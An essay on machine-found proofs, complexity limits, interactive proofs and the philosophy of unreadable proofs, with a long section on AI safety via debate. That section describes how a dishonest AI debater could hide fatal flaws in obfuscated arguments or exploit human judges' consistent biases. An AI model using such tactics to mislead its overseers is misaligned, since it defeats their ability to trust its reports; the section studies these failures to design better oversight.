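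The reason comes from satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether a formula built from variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some assignment of true or false to its variables. We can turn any such formula into the first-order statement "if 0 and 1 are different, then there are objects *x*₁, *x*₂, … for which the formula holds", where "*x*₁ = 1" replaces the first variable, and so on. If a suitable assignment exists, naming it and checking it gives a short proof. If none exists, the statement is false in a world whose only objects are 0 and 1, so pure logic cannot prove it. Anyone who could quickly tell whether short proofs exist could therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

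Gödel raised this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, years before anyone had defined NP. In the translation that Buss reproduces, he asked how fast the running time of the best possible machine for bounded provability grows with *n*. If it grew only like *n* or *n*², he wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, except for choosing axioms. One could choose *n* so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. Gödel thought such slow growth was quite possible. It would imply that P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt but nobody has disproved.

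Gödel remarked that the running time must grow at least in proportion to *n*, and Buss later proved this, but it is a very weak lower bound. Buss's argument that the true growth is much faster relies on the informal premise that mathematical discovery is inherently difficult for humans and machines, even when they work together, and that part of the difficulty is finding proofs of moderate length. This premise rests on experience, so new experience with AI can weaken it.

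### Dean and Naibo's argument and the results of 2026

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) defend a similar view at greater length. They treat proof discovery as the general problem of deciding which statements follow from given axioms. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves this problem in full. Restricted versions of the problem can still be impractical. Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication, has an algorithm that settles every statement, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that the running time of any such algorithm grows faster than exponentially. Dean and Naibo conclude that settling open questions will remain difficult for computers for essentially the same reason it is difficult for people.

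An obvious objection is that mathematicians care about particular statements, which may be easier than the general problem. Dean and Naibo, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, accepted that enough successes with such statements could make their argument look obsolete. They answered by examining three computer results from 1996 to 2024. They argued that in each case the computer used a form of brute force, and the result was equivalent to a statement of the form "there is a number with this easily checked property". A program can confirm a true statement of that form by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on, but it cannot confirm a statement about all numbers this way. They knew of no machine that had resolved a significant open question of this second form.

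In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one can reverse a system of polynomial equations. Others had verified the result by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). A counterexample has exactly the logical form that Dean and Naibo describe, but Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), considered it highly unlikely that brute force would have found this one.

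Other results contradict their description. In the same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that in any network where every link lies on some loop, one can choose loops that together use each link exactly twice. There are infinitely many such networks, so checking them one by one could never confirm the conjecture. According to the newsletter adambspencer, the prompt called for up to 64 subagents to pursue different mathematical approaches while others looked for errors. The Riemann hypothesis, which was settled in November, is also equivalent to a claim about all numbers, and Dean and Naibo had listed it among their examples of substantial open questions.

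To say that a statement has a proof is to say that something exists, so a machine could in principle search for it. But this applies to every provable statement, so logical form gives no reason to expect some theorems to stay out of reach of machines. The theorems of Church, Turing, Fischer and Rabin guarantee that any method will fail or take impossibly long on some statements, but they give little indication of whether those statements include the questions mathematicians actually ask. The weakest part of the argument is therefore the assumption that the questions people ask are as hard as the general problem.

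### Humans as polynomial-time machines

Okamoto and Kashima (2005), in *Resource Bounded Unprovability of Computational Lower Bounds (Part 1)*, try to derive a limit on what humans can prove from a limit on what they can compute. They model people and all their available computers as a polynomial-time machine, one whose number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input size. Their main theorem is that no PTM-ω-consistent extension of PA can prove P ≠ NP. Roughly, a theory is PTM-ω-consistent if it cannot prove that an example exists somewhere above *n* when no polynomial-time machine could prove that one exists fairly close to *n*.

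A theory that proves P ≠ NP would have to break this condition. Under some further assumptions, it would then need an axiom whose instances no polynomial-time machine could keep proving from PA, one after another. Okamoto and Kashima suggest that humans could not recognise such an axiom as true. If so, P ≠ NP might be true but have no proof that humans could accept.

Ladha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that PA satisfies their condition, so they have not shown that P ≠ NP is unprovable even in PA. They also concede that polynomial time is a loose model of human ability, since it includes running times that grow like *n*^10000. In reply to this common objection, they argue that the problems people care about usually have much smaller exponents. For example, the first polynomial-time method for linear programming, a common kind of optimisation problem, took time that grew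 like *n*⁴, and later methods brought the exponent down to about 2.38.

A more basic difficulty is that polynomial time describes how work grows over infinitely many inputs, while P ≠ NP is a single sentence. If it has a proof, some program can print that proof in constant time. Okamoto and Kashima acknowledge that a single formal proof is finite and has no asymptotic property, so their argument has to use the infinitely many instances of an axiom. But people usually accept an axiom, such as induction, because they understand the general principle, rather than by proving its instances one at a time. Humans might therefore be able to recognise an axiom as true even if its instances are hard to prove.

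### The largest computer proofs

The longest proofs anyone has produced come from satisfiability solvers, which are programs that look for a way to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. If no assignment works, the solver can write out a proof of that, and a separate program can check it.

A famous example is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The task is to colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to show that this is possible for numbers up to 7,824 but no further. *Computer generated math proof is largest ever at 200 terabytes* (2016) reports that the search took about two days on 800 processor cores. CNRS News' *The Longest Proof in the History of Mathematics* (2016) estimates that a person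 would need 10 billion years to read the result.

*Schur Number Five* (2017) gives an even larger proof. It shows that the numbers from 1 to 160 can be coloured with five colours so that no *a*, *b* and *c* of the same colour satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*, but that the numbers from 1 to 161 cannot. Even compressed, the proof takes up more than two petabytes, about ten times as much as the Pythagorean triples proof, and it is among the largest ever checked. According to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019), checking it took about 36 years of processor time, compared with about 4 for the earlier proof. Both checks were practical because the work was spread over many processors.

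Figures like these depend on how one writes the proof down. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reconstructed the Pythagorean triples proof, which took up 175 terabytes in one format and 389 terabytes in a more detailed one that was easier to check. The original team had published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone could regenerate the full proof. Formal proofs in Lean vary in the same way. For example, the 13-million-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem formalises a proof by Andrew Wiles that is 129 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE.

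A better method can also make a search much shorter. In *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) study which patterns of majority preference can arise when five voters each rank a list of options. For one highly symmetrical pattern on 23 options, a general-purpose solver had given no answer after six weeks. Their own search, which places one option at a time and exploits the pattern's symmetries, showed in 22 hours on a laptop that no five voters can produce it.

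The length of a proof found by a machine is only an upper bound on the length of the theorem's shortest proof. Boolos proved a lower bound, but only for a specially constructed inference in one particular system. Nobody has ruled out a one-page proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem from the standard axioms of set theory.

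## How a weak checker can question a stronger prover

Nobody can read a proof that fills two petabytes, but a person could question the machine that found it. On the interactive reading, humans can prove whatever a stronger prover can convince them of through such questioning, even if they do not trust the prover. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff made this idea precise in the mid-1980s by defining an interactive proof as a conversation between a prover with unlimited computing power and a checker who has little time but can make random choices. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, states two requirements. An honest prover must convince the checker of a true statement with probability at least 2/3, and no prover may convince the checker of a false statement with probability above 1/3. By repeating the conversation and taking the majority outcome, the checker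 can make both kinds of error negligibly likely.

The random choices are essential. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the transcript would be an ordinary proof.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol lets a checker confirm the total of a huge number of terms without adding them. A case with four terms shows how it works. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*xy* + *x* + 3, with all arithmetic done modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. When *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, *g* takes the values 3, 3, 4 and 6, which add up to 16. Suppose the prover claims this total, and the checker knows the formula for *g* but has not done the addition.

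1. The prover adds up over *y* only and sends *g*(*X*, 0) + *g*(*X*, 1), which is 4*X* + 6.
2. The checker puts in 0 and 1 for *X*. The results, 6 and 10, add up to 16, as claimed.
3. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 16, say 5, and puts it in for *X*. The result is 26, which is 9 modulo 17. The prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 9.
4. The prover sends *g*(5, *Y*), which is 10*Y* + 8. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 8 and 18, which add up to 26, or 9 again.
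5. The checker picks another random number, say 3. The prover's expression gives 38, which is 4 modulo 17. The checker then works out *g*(5, 3) directly from the formula, also gets 4, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 15. The true line, 4*X* + 6, would fail the first test, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 3*X* + 6, which gives 6 and 9 and so passes. But two different lines agree in at most one place, and these agree only at *X* = 0, which the checker picks with probability 1/17. If it picks any other number, the prover has to defend another false claim. At 5, for example, the false line gives 4 where the true value is 9. The prover must then send a second false line, such as 5*Y* + 8, which again agrees with the true one in only one place. If the checker then picks 3, this line gives 6, but *g*(5, 3) is 4, so the checker rejects the claim. The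 prover has two chances to get lucky, each with probability at most 1/17, so the checker accepts the false total with probability at most 2/17, or about 12%.

This works only if the prover must send each line before it learns the random number. A prover that knew the checker would pick 5 could send 6*X* + 13, which passes the first test and gives the true value, 9, at 5. After that it could answer honestly.

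A larger modulus makes an error less likely. MIT proves that with *m* variables, each raised to at most the power *d*, the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most *md* divided by the modulus. If *g* has 100 variables, *d* is 1 and the modulus is a prime with 128 binary digits, the sum has 2^100 terms, but the conversation has only 100 rounds and the chance of error is below one in 10^36.

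Sums like this can express questions of logic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*. Summing the resulting polynomial over all combinations of 0 and 1 counts the assignments that make the formula true. By the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem, this count is zero for a formula with one variable for each number up to 7,825. In principle, a conversation of 7,825 rounds could replace the 200-terabyte proof. But a prover following the protocol directly would have to add 2^7825 terms, which no machine can do. Later protocols built from sum-check keep the prover's work manageable for many computations, especially those whose steps can mostly run in parallel.

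### How far interaction reaches

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, however long it takes. Adi Shamir proved that these are exactly the problems with interactive proofs, a result written as IP = PSPACE. A program can search for a proof of at most *n* symbols by testing every string up to that length, one after another, while reusing the same memory. A powerful enough prover could therefore convince a checker that a statement has *no* proof of at most *n* symbols. Nobody knows a general way to write a short conventional proof of such a fact.

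A prover can also answer every possible question in advance by writing its proof in a special code, called a probabilistically checkable proof. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) summarises the main theorem about these. If a program can check solutions to a problem in polynomial time, as it can with formal proofs, there is an efficient way to encode the solutions so that reading three randomly chosen bits is a meaningful test. One test is weak evidence, but the checker can repeat it.

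This has mattered less for mathematics than one might expect. In a comment under Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post about the growing role of Lean, someone who teaches the theorem complained that Lean had made it obsolete for checking proofs. The complaint is partly right, because a kernel checks every step, which leaves no sampling error, and can handle proofs the length of the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Random checks are more useful when even running the kernel takes too much computation. *Proof verification by polynomial Fingerprinting* (2025) sketches such a method for formal proofs that certify the results of computer programs, where complete checking is slow.

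A checker who questions two provers separately can learn even more, much as a detective can by interviewing suspects in different rooms. *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024) recounts that two provers who cannot communicate can convince a checker of the answer to any problem in NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. If the provers also share quantum entanglement, they can coordinate their answers in otherwise impossible ways. This helps them cheat, but it also lets the checker set harder tasks. In *MIP\*=RE* (2020), Ji, Natarajan and colleagues proved that entangled provers can convince a checker of any "yes" answer that a machine could confirm in a finite time, however long. For instance, they can convince a checker that a given program eventually stops.

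The theorems of any formal system also fall into this class, since a machine can list them. Two entangled provers could therefore convince a person that Boolos's conclusion follows from his premises in first-order logic, although nobody could write out the derivation. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) proves that, under a different mathematical model of entanglement, provers can convince a checker that a program *never* stops. This covers every Π₁ truth, including the consistency of any consistent formal system. But both results assume all-powerful provers. To use the second result in general, the provers would have to solve the halting problem, which no machine can do.

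### Convincing someone without telling them why

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted proofs that reveal nothing except that the statement is true. They made "nothing" precise by requiring that the checker could have produced a realistic transcript of the conversation without the prover's help. *State of the Art Report* (2023) gives the formal version, in which a fast program generates transcripts that no other fast program can distinguish from real ones. The game with the red and green balls meets this requirement because its transcript is a list of coin tosses, each followed by the right answer, and the colour-blind person could have written that list alone.

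Sum-check fails the test because the expression 4*X* + 6 reveals two partial sums. ZKProof (2020) explains that cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes, can fix this.

Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a method that works for every formal proof. It uses a puzzle in which one has to colour the dots of a network with three colours so that linked dots always differ. The puzzle is NP-complete, so a program can quickly build a network that has such a colouring exactly when a given statement has a formal proof of at most a given length. The conversation then goes as follows:

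1. The prover colours the network, swaps the three colours around at random and covers every dot.
2. The checker picks a link, and the prover uncovers the two dots that it joins.
3. If the colours match, the checker rejects the claim. If they differ, the prover covers the dots, swaps the colours around again, and the checker picks another link.

In each round, the checker sees only two different colours in random order. If the network has no valid colouring, at least one link joins two dots of the same colour. With 1,000 links, each round exposes the prover with probability at least 1/1,000. After 20,000 rounds, the chance that the checker has missed the lie is at most about one in 500 million. In practice, cryptographic commitments replace the covers, so the colouring stays secret only as long as nobody can break them.

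*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the example of someone with a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time. That person could convince experts that the proof exists while revealing nothing about it except an upper bound on its length. The experts would have extremely strong evidence that the theorem is true, but they would not have checked a derivation or learned why the theorem holds, and they would have no proof to follow, teach or adapt to another problem.

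The checker could not pass the evidence on, either, because anyone could have made up the transcript. It is evidence only for someone who chose the questions or trusts whoever did. Cryptographers can solve this problem by using a scrambling function to compute the "random" questions from the prover's own messages. Anyone can check the resulting certificate, but its reliability depends on the assumption that no prover can find messages that produce convenient questions.

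### Debate between two AI systems

The final test in all these protocols must be a precise calculation, but many questions about an AI system's work depend on human opinion, such as whether a contract is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the theorem about three random bits both fail for computations that consult a "black box", which gives answers without revealing how it reaches them. The sum-check example shows why, because its last step used *g*(5, 3), although *x* and *y* were supposed to be 0 or 1. The formula for *g* can still be evaluated there, but a person's answers to yes-or-no questions don't provide a value for an input of 5.

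In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed replacing the random questions with a second AI system. The two systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides who wins. To analyse this, they replaced the human with a polynomial-time program. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has such a judge program for which the correct side wins if both sides play perfectly, in a debate whose number of turns is polynomial in the question's length.

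Counting primes illustrates the method. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 and has to say how many lie in each half of the range. She might say 15 below 50, which is correct, and 11 from 50 to 99, which is one too many. Bob points to the second half, and Alice has to split it again. After a few more rounds, she has to claim that a particular number, such as 91, is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing it by 7. For a range of 2^100 numbers, this takes about 100 rounds. Because Bob knows which half contains the error each time, the judge only has to check Alice's additions and one number.

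The judge does not have to read much either. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, its result and its two inputs, which takes 23 bits for a computation with about a million steps. The paper shows that whenever efficient debate can settle a problem, the judge can decide after reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. However, this too assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power.

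### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and Bob may know that Alice is lying without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this in *Debate update* with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the claim in two: it has no prime factor below some number *X*, and none above it. Bob knows that at least one half is false, but he would need to know something about the factors to say which. Splitting the halves further doesn't help, because almost every small claim the judge might check will be true.

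Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool anyone, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried by debates between people on physics questions, where dishonest debaters could build long arguments that looked just like honest ones but contained a fatal error that was very hard to locate. A debater can do this by repeatedly choosing a plausible subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is false, and arguing that it supports the answer. After enough steps, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to "prove" the answer.

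These obfuscated arguments undermine the central claim of the 2018 proposal, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own computing power.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her argument in full, in steps that a human could judge. Bob can then check each step and point to a wrong one. The judge makes a fixed number of judgements, however long the argument is, and the honest side needs only slightly more computation than it takes to carry out the argument. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one of their examples, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. If she leaves out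 a study as flawed and Bob objects, people have to judge only that study.

The drawback is that a full argument may be far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI system that has learned shortcuts which people cannot judge directly. Suppose its reasoning takes a thousand steps, and each would take a thousand more to explain to a human, for a million in total. Alice could reduce this to about two thousand by expanding only the step that Bob disputes, but this works only if Bob can tell which step is wrong. If he can't, the problem returns.

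*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob a different job. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns points in proportion to his error. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will then find it hard to earn many points because she can't identify an estimate that is badly wrong, so she gains little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

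However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many subclaims a little. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs an argument that is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

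### How much redundancy an argument needs

Two results from 2026 show how much a weak checker depends on the stability of the prover's argument. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let Bob either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to dispute. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and names 66 that do. If most do not, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim at random, and the chance that twenty independent picks all miss is below 1%. But if Alice names only 50 papers, a single mistake could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

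Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 when two-thirds of the papers support the conclusion. If each subclaim in turn rests on others, through *d* levels, the number of debates needed to expose a lie reliably grows roughly like ρ^*d*. When ρ is 4 and there are five levels, with each claim resting on 99 subclaims, ρ^*d* is 1,024, while a complete search would cover about 9.5 billion subclaims. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better than ρ^*d*. In their protocol, the honest strategy is best for each debater whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that Bob can win on average over many questions, with a strategy that depends on Alice's.

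Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar boundary with one prover instead of two debaters. They build interactive proofs for computations that consult human judgement, provided that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the judgements were wrong. If the computation can tolerate errors in 1% of them, one version of the protocol needs on the order of a hundred judgements, however many the full computation uses. They also explain that some such condition is necessary, because the checker can't safely skip any judgement if the result depends on every one being right.

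Ordinary mathematical proofs are at the bad end of this scale because a proof usually fails if any of its steps fails. When Alice splits a proof into *q* parts that all have to be correct, ρ equals *q*, and ρ^*d* is as large as the number of steps in the proof, so the 2026 debate protocol saves nothing over checking every step. This hardly matters for a formal proof, since a kernel can check every step with little computation. It matters for long informal arguments in which people have to judge each step, unless someone can add independent lines of support.

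### What the theorems assume about people

Sum-check and the other classical protocols need a question already stated in full mathematical detail and a checker who follows the instructions. Random arithmetic slips would mostly lead a person to reject true claims, because a slip is unlikely to make two different numbers equal. Skipping a test is more dangerous. In an example from MIT, a cheating prover passes every check except the last one, so a person who skipped that check would accept a false claim. A person who handed the arithmetic to a computer would avoid most slips, but would then have to trust the computer.

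Debate can handle informal questions, but in its theorems the judge's answers to small questions are correct by definition. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, an AI system can win by exploiting the mistake, and the result will still count as correct under the theorems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for judges whose answers vary at random, but leave open what happens when judges are wrong about some questions. The early experimental evidence is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helps human judges, while *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that their biases affect who wins.

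The debaters have to meet conditions too. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and said only experiments could show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a given setting. Training would have to bring both systems close to the best possible play. Chen and colleagues object that it may be unrealistic to assume that the two systems are equally capable and that one is truthful. If neither system has a reason to expose the other's lies, the debate theorems give the judge no protection.

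## Does a proof nobody can read give knowledge?

An interactive proof can convince a verifier that a theorem is true without providing a derivation to follow. People who accept a formal proof that nobody has read are in a similar position, except that a complete derivation exists and a program has checked every step. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether accepting a proof this way is enough for mathematical knowledge, starting with whether something unreadable can be a proof at all.

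### Surveyability and the four colour theorem

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that a proof must be surveyable. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* explains that people must be able to reproduce such a proof and recognise whether they have reproduced the same one, though it need not be short or easy. In the notation that writes 2 as SS0, for example, 8,051 is a zero preceded by 8,051 copies of S. Nobody can tell that string from one with 8,052 copies just by looking. A proof in this notation that 83 × 97 = 8,051 would convince people only after they had counted the symbols, and they would count in ordinary numerals. Wittgenstein concluded that the long derivation cannot justify the ordinary calculation.

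Computers can now reproduce proofs. Dozens of people compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and, according to the Lean community blog, obtained the same exported file. They needed a computer to confirm that their copies matched symbol for symbol.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko used surveyability to challenge the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem. In outline, the argument is:

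1. Mathematicians count something as a proof only if they can survey it.
2. Nobody has surveyed the computer's part of the four colour proof, and nobody is likely to.
3. Mathematicians nevertheless say that they have a proof of the theorem.
4. So they have changed what they mean by "proof".

Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, quote Tymoczko's summary of the case of the four-colour theorem (4CT): "no mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT". Tymoczko thought the proof had a gap that a computer experiment filled. If so, people know the theorem only a posteriori, through evidence from experience. Traditional proofs are supposed to give a priori knowledge, which rests on reasoning alone.

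Tymoczko also imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who proved so many important results that other Martians began to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. This looks like an appeal to authority, and "the computer says" has the same form. Tymoczko agreed that we have much better grounds for trusting computers than for trusting Simon, but those grounds are empirical.

### Can relying on a machine give a priori knowledge?

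The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people recognise one. Surveying a proof is a way to check it, so mathematicians who use a computer have changed their method of checking but not their concept of proof. This fits formal proof well, since whether each step follows a rule does not depend on whether anyone checks it. But it does not answer Tymoczko's other claim, that our knowledge of the theorem depends on evidence about how a machine behaved.

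Tanswell and Berg report that Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered that claim in the same year by pointing out that many traditional proofs also depend on the empirical assumption that a person calculated correctly. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 on paper trusts their eyes, memory and arithmetic. If that makes the result a posteriori, a lot of mathematics was a posteriori long before computers. The argument shows that these proofs are like computer proofs, but not whether both kinds are a priori or neither is.

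The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in the 1990s that knowledge can be a priori even when it relies on memory or on other people's words. Nobody can hold a long proof in mind, so a reader who has reached line 200 relies on remembering line 3. Burge held that memory preserves the earlier result along with the reader's justification for it. The reader does not have to argue that their memory is usually reliable and that line 3 is therefore probably true. Similarly, he held that we are entitled to accept a claim we understand when it is presented as true, unless we have stronger reasons not to. Hearing or reading the words gives us access to the claim but is not part of the evidence for it. Burge extended this view to computers, so a person could know the four colour theorem a priori from a machine's output.

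AI language models can write fluent proofs that are wrong, so people often have reason to doubt them. Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey discuss this problem in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). They agree with Burge that people can know the four colour theorem a priori, because the program used to prove it automated human forms of reasoning. They think neural networks are too opaque to give people a priori knowledge in the same way. But they think people can have a priori knowledge if a proof checker that automates human checking accepts the network's output, even if the proof is too long to survey. On their view, people could know the Riemann hypothesis a priori if a kernel accepted a proof of it.

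Tanswell and Berg disagree, arguing that proofs from language models can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become, and that neither human nor computer checking fixes this. One of their reasons is that nobody can be sure a model has settled on the same concepts as human mathematicians. A model might have used "prime" correctly in every case so far and still use it differently from us in the next one. This worry is serious for proofs in ordinary language but much less so for formal proofs, because the kernel applies fixed rules to written definitions, whatever concepts the model used to find the proof. The worry applies again if a model also translates the original question into a formal statement.

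Their other main point is that mathematicians do not accept every reliable method as a proof. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a number is prime by doing a calculation with a random number, called a base. A prime always passes, and a composite number fails for at least three-quarters of the possible bases. A composite number therefore has less than a one in a trillion chance of passing twenty independent tests. Passing all twenty may be more reliable evidence than many published proofs, but mathematicians still don't call it a proof.

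The philosopher Kenny Easwaran explains this by transferability, the requirement that an expert can become convinced by considering the steps of a proof alone. Someone who reads the results of twenty Miller–Rabin tests also has to believe that the bases were random, much as someone who reads the transcript of an interactive proof has to trust whoever chose the questions. A Lean proof doesn't have this problem, since sceptics can run it through their own checker. But they still aren't considering the steps, so the proof is transferable only if experts are allowed to use a tool. Tanswell and Berg joke that people might have the patience to check even the four colour configurations, since the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels.

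### Theorems that people read, teach and reuse

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis used their 1979 argument, that theorems become reliable as people read, teach and use them, to attack formal proofs that software works correctly. They cited the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which hardly anyone reads. When other work relies on a theorem, a false one will probably cause trouble. But formal proofs about software are long, dull and specific to one program, so nobody teaches them or builds on them. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis concluded that people could believe such proofs only on faith. (The philosopher James Fetzer later raised a separate objection, about whether any proof can guarantee what a physical machine does.)

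The record of proof assistants contradicts this conclusion. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) count two pieces of formally verified software as real progress: CompCert, which translates C programs into machine code, and seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that testing C compilers with randomly generated programs had exposed more than 325 bugs. In about six years of processor time, they found no case in which the verified part of CompCert produced wrong code. People who trust CompCert because of its proof therefore have good evidence, even if they have never read the proof.

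People can apply the social process to the checker instead of to each proof, which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis did not foresee. When many people read a kernel, rewrite it in other programming languages and try to break it, they gain reason to trust every proof it accepts. They can also examine a formal statement before anyone has proved it. For example, experts in Lean and number theory carefully vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

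A formal proof can give people a reason to believe a theorem without being something they can easily use. Early in 2026 the company Math Inc used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* describes a massive pushback from the people who build the Mathlib library. Some of this was about credit, since they had been working on the same project for years. But they also had a technical reason not to merge 200,000 lines of unaudited code. A library needs general definitions and lemmas that other proofs can build on, and there was no intelligible way to build on this code.

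### Knowledge that no single person holds

Even before AI wrote proofs, mathematicians relied on some that no individual could survey. Tanswell and Berg note that even people who worked on the classification of finite simple groups think its proof contains many errors, but expect that experts could correct them without substantial new mathematics. This is reasonable, just as an author can be confident about every page of a book but still expect a mistake somewhere. Specialists also have some reason to think that someone would have noticed a serious error, because the classification has been used so much.

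It is less clear who knows the theorem. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom had all the evidence for its result. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence, or the group knows it and no member does. The same choice applies to the classification. Anyone who rejects both options has to say that nobody knows the theorem, although mathematicians have long used it in other proofs.

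The Riemann hypothesis proof is harder to fit into this picture. A thousand people reading one line a minute could cover all 17 million lines in about five weeks of eight-hour days. But each would see only about 17,000 lines, and the group might still not understand how the parts fit together. Every part of the classification had a human author who could explain it to specialists in neighbouring areas, whereas nobody had read most of the Lean code when the Lean community certified it.

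The community did collectively hold the evidence that the proof is correct. Some people had vetted the statement, some had written checkers, and others had compiled the code. Hadari and Koberda (2026) write in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that this let the community publicly explain its grounds for accepting the theorem. Explaining why the argument works, which ideas matter and where else they might lead was a further task. They think a community can also hold understanding collectively, but must first develop it.

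### What a correct proof can leave out

In 1999 the mathematician Yehuda Rav imagined a machine that could instantly determine whether any mathematical statement is true. If truth were all that mathematicians wanted, they could then stop writing proofs. Rav thought this would be a disaster, because people develop new methods and concepts while searching for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson similarly conclude that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. A correct proof can establish something trivial, or something unconnected to the rest of mathematics. Even when the theorem matters, they think the value of proof lies in the work of finding good definitions, conjectures and techniques, not in the finished text.

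Weatherall and Wolfson's argument does not show that people who have only a certificate don't know the theorem. They deliberately avoid centring their case on justification, so someone can accept all of it and still say that the Riemann hypothesis is known to be true. A machine's proof may also contain techniques that people later extract and use.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives an older example of ideas outlasting a proof. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves fifth-degree equations. Mathematicians have essentially forgotten his proof, but Évariste Galois's way of thinking about these equations transformed algebra.

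Length is not the only thing that makes a proof hard to read. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, discusses a theorem that William McCune proved with a program called OTTER. It concerns groups, which are collections of things that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians usually define a group with several axioms, but McCune showed that one equation is enough:

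*x* · (*y* · (((*z* · *z*⁻¹) · (*u* · *y*)⁻¹) · *x*))⁻¹ = *u*

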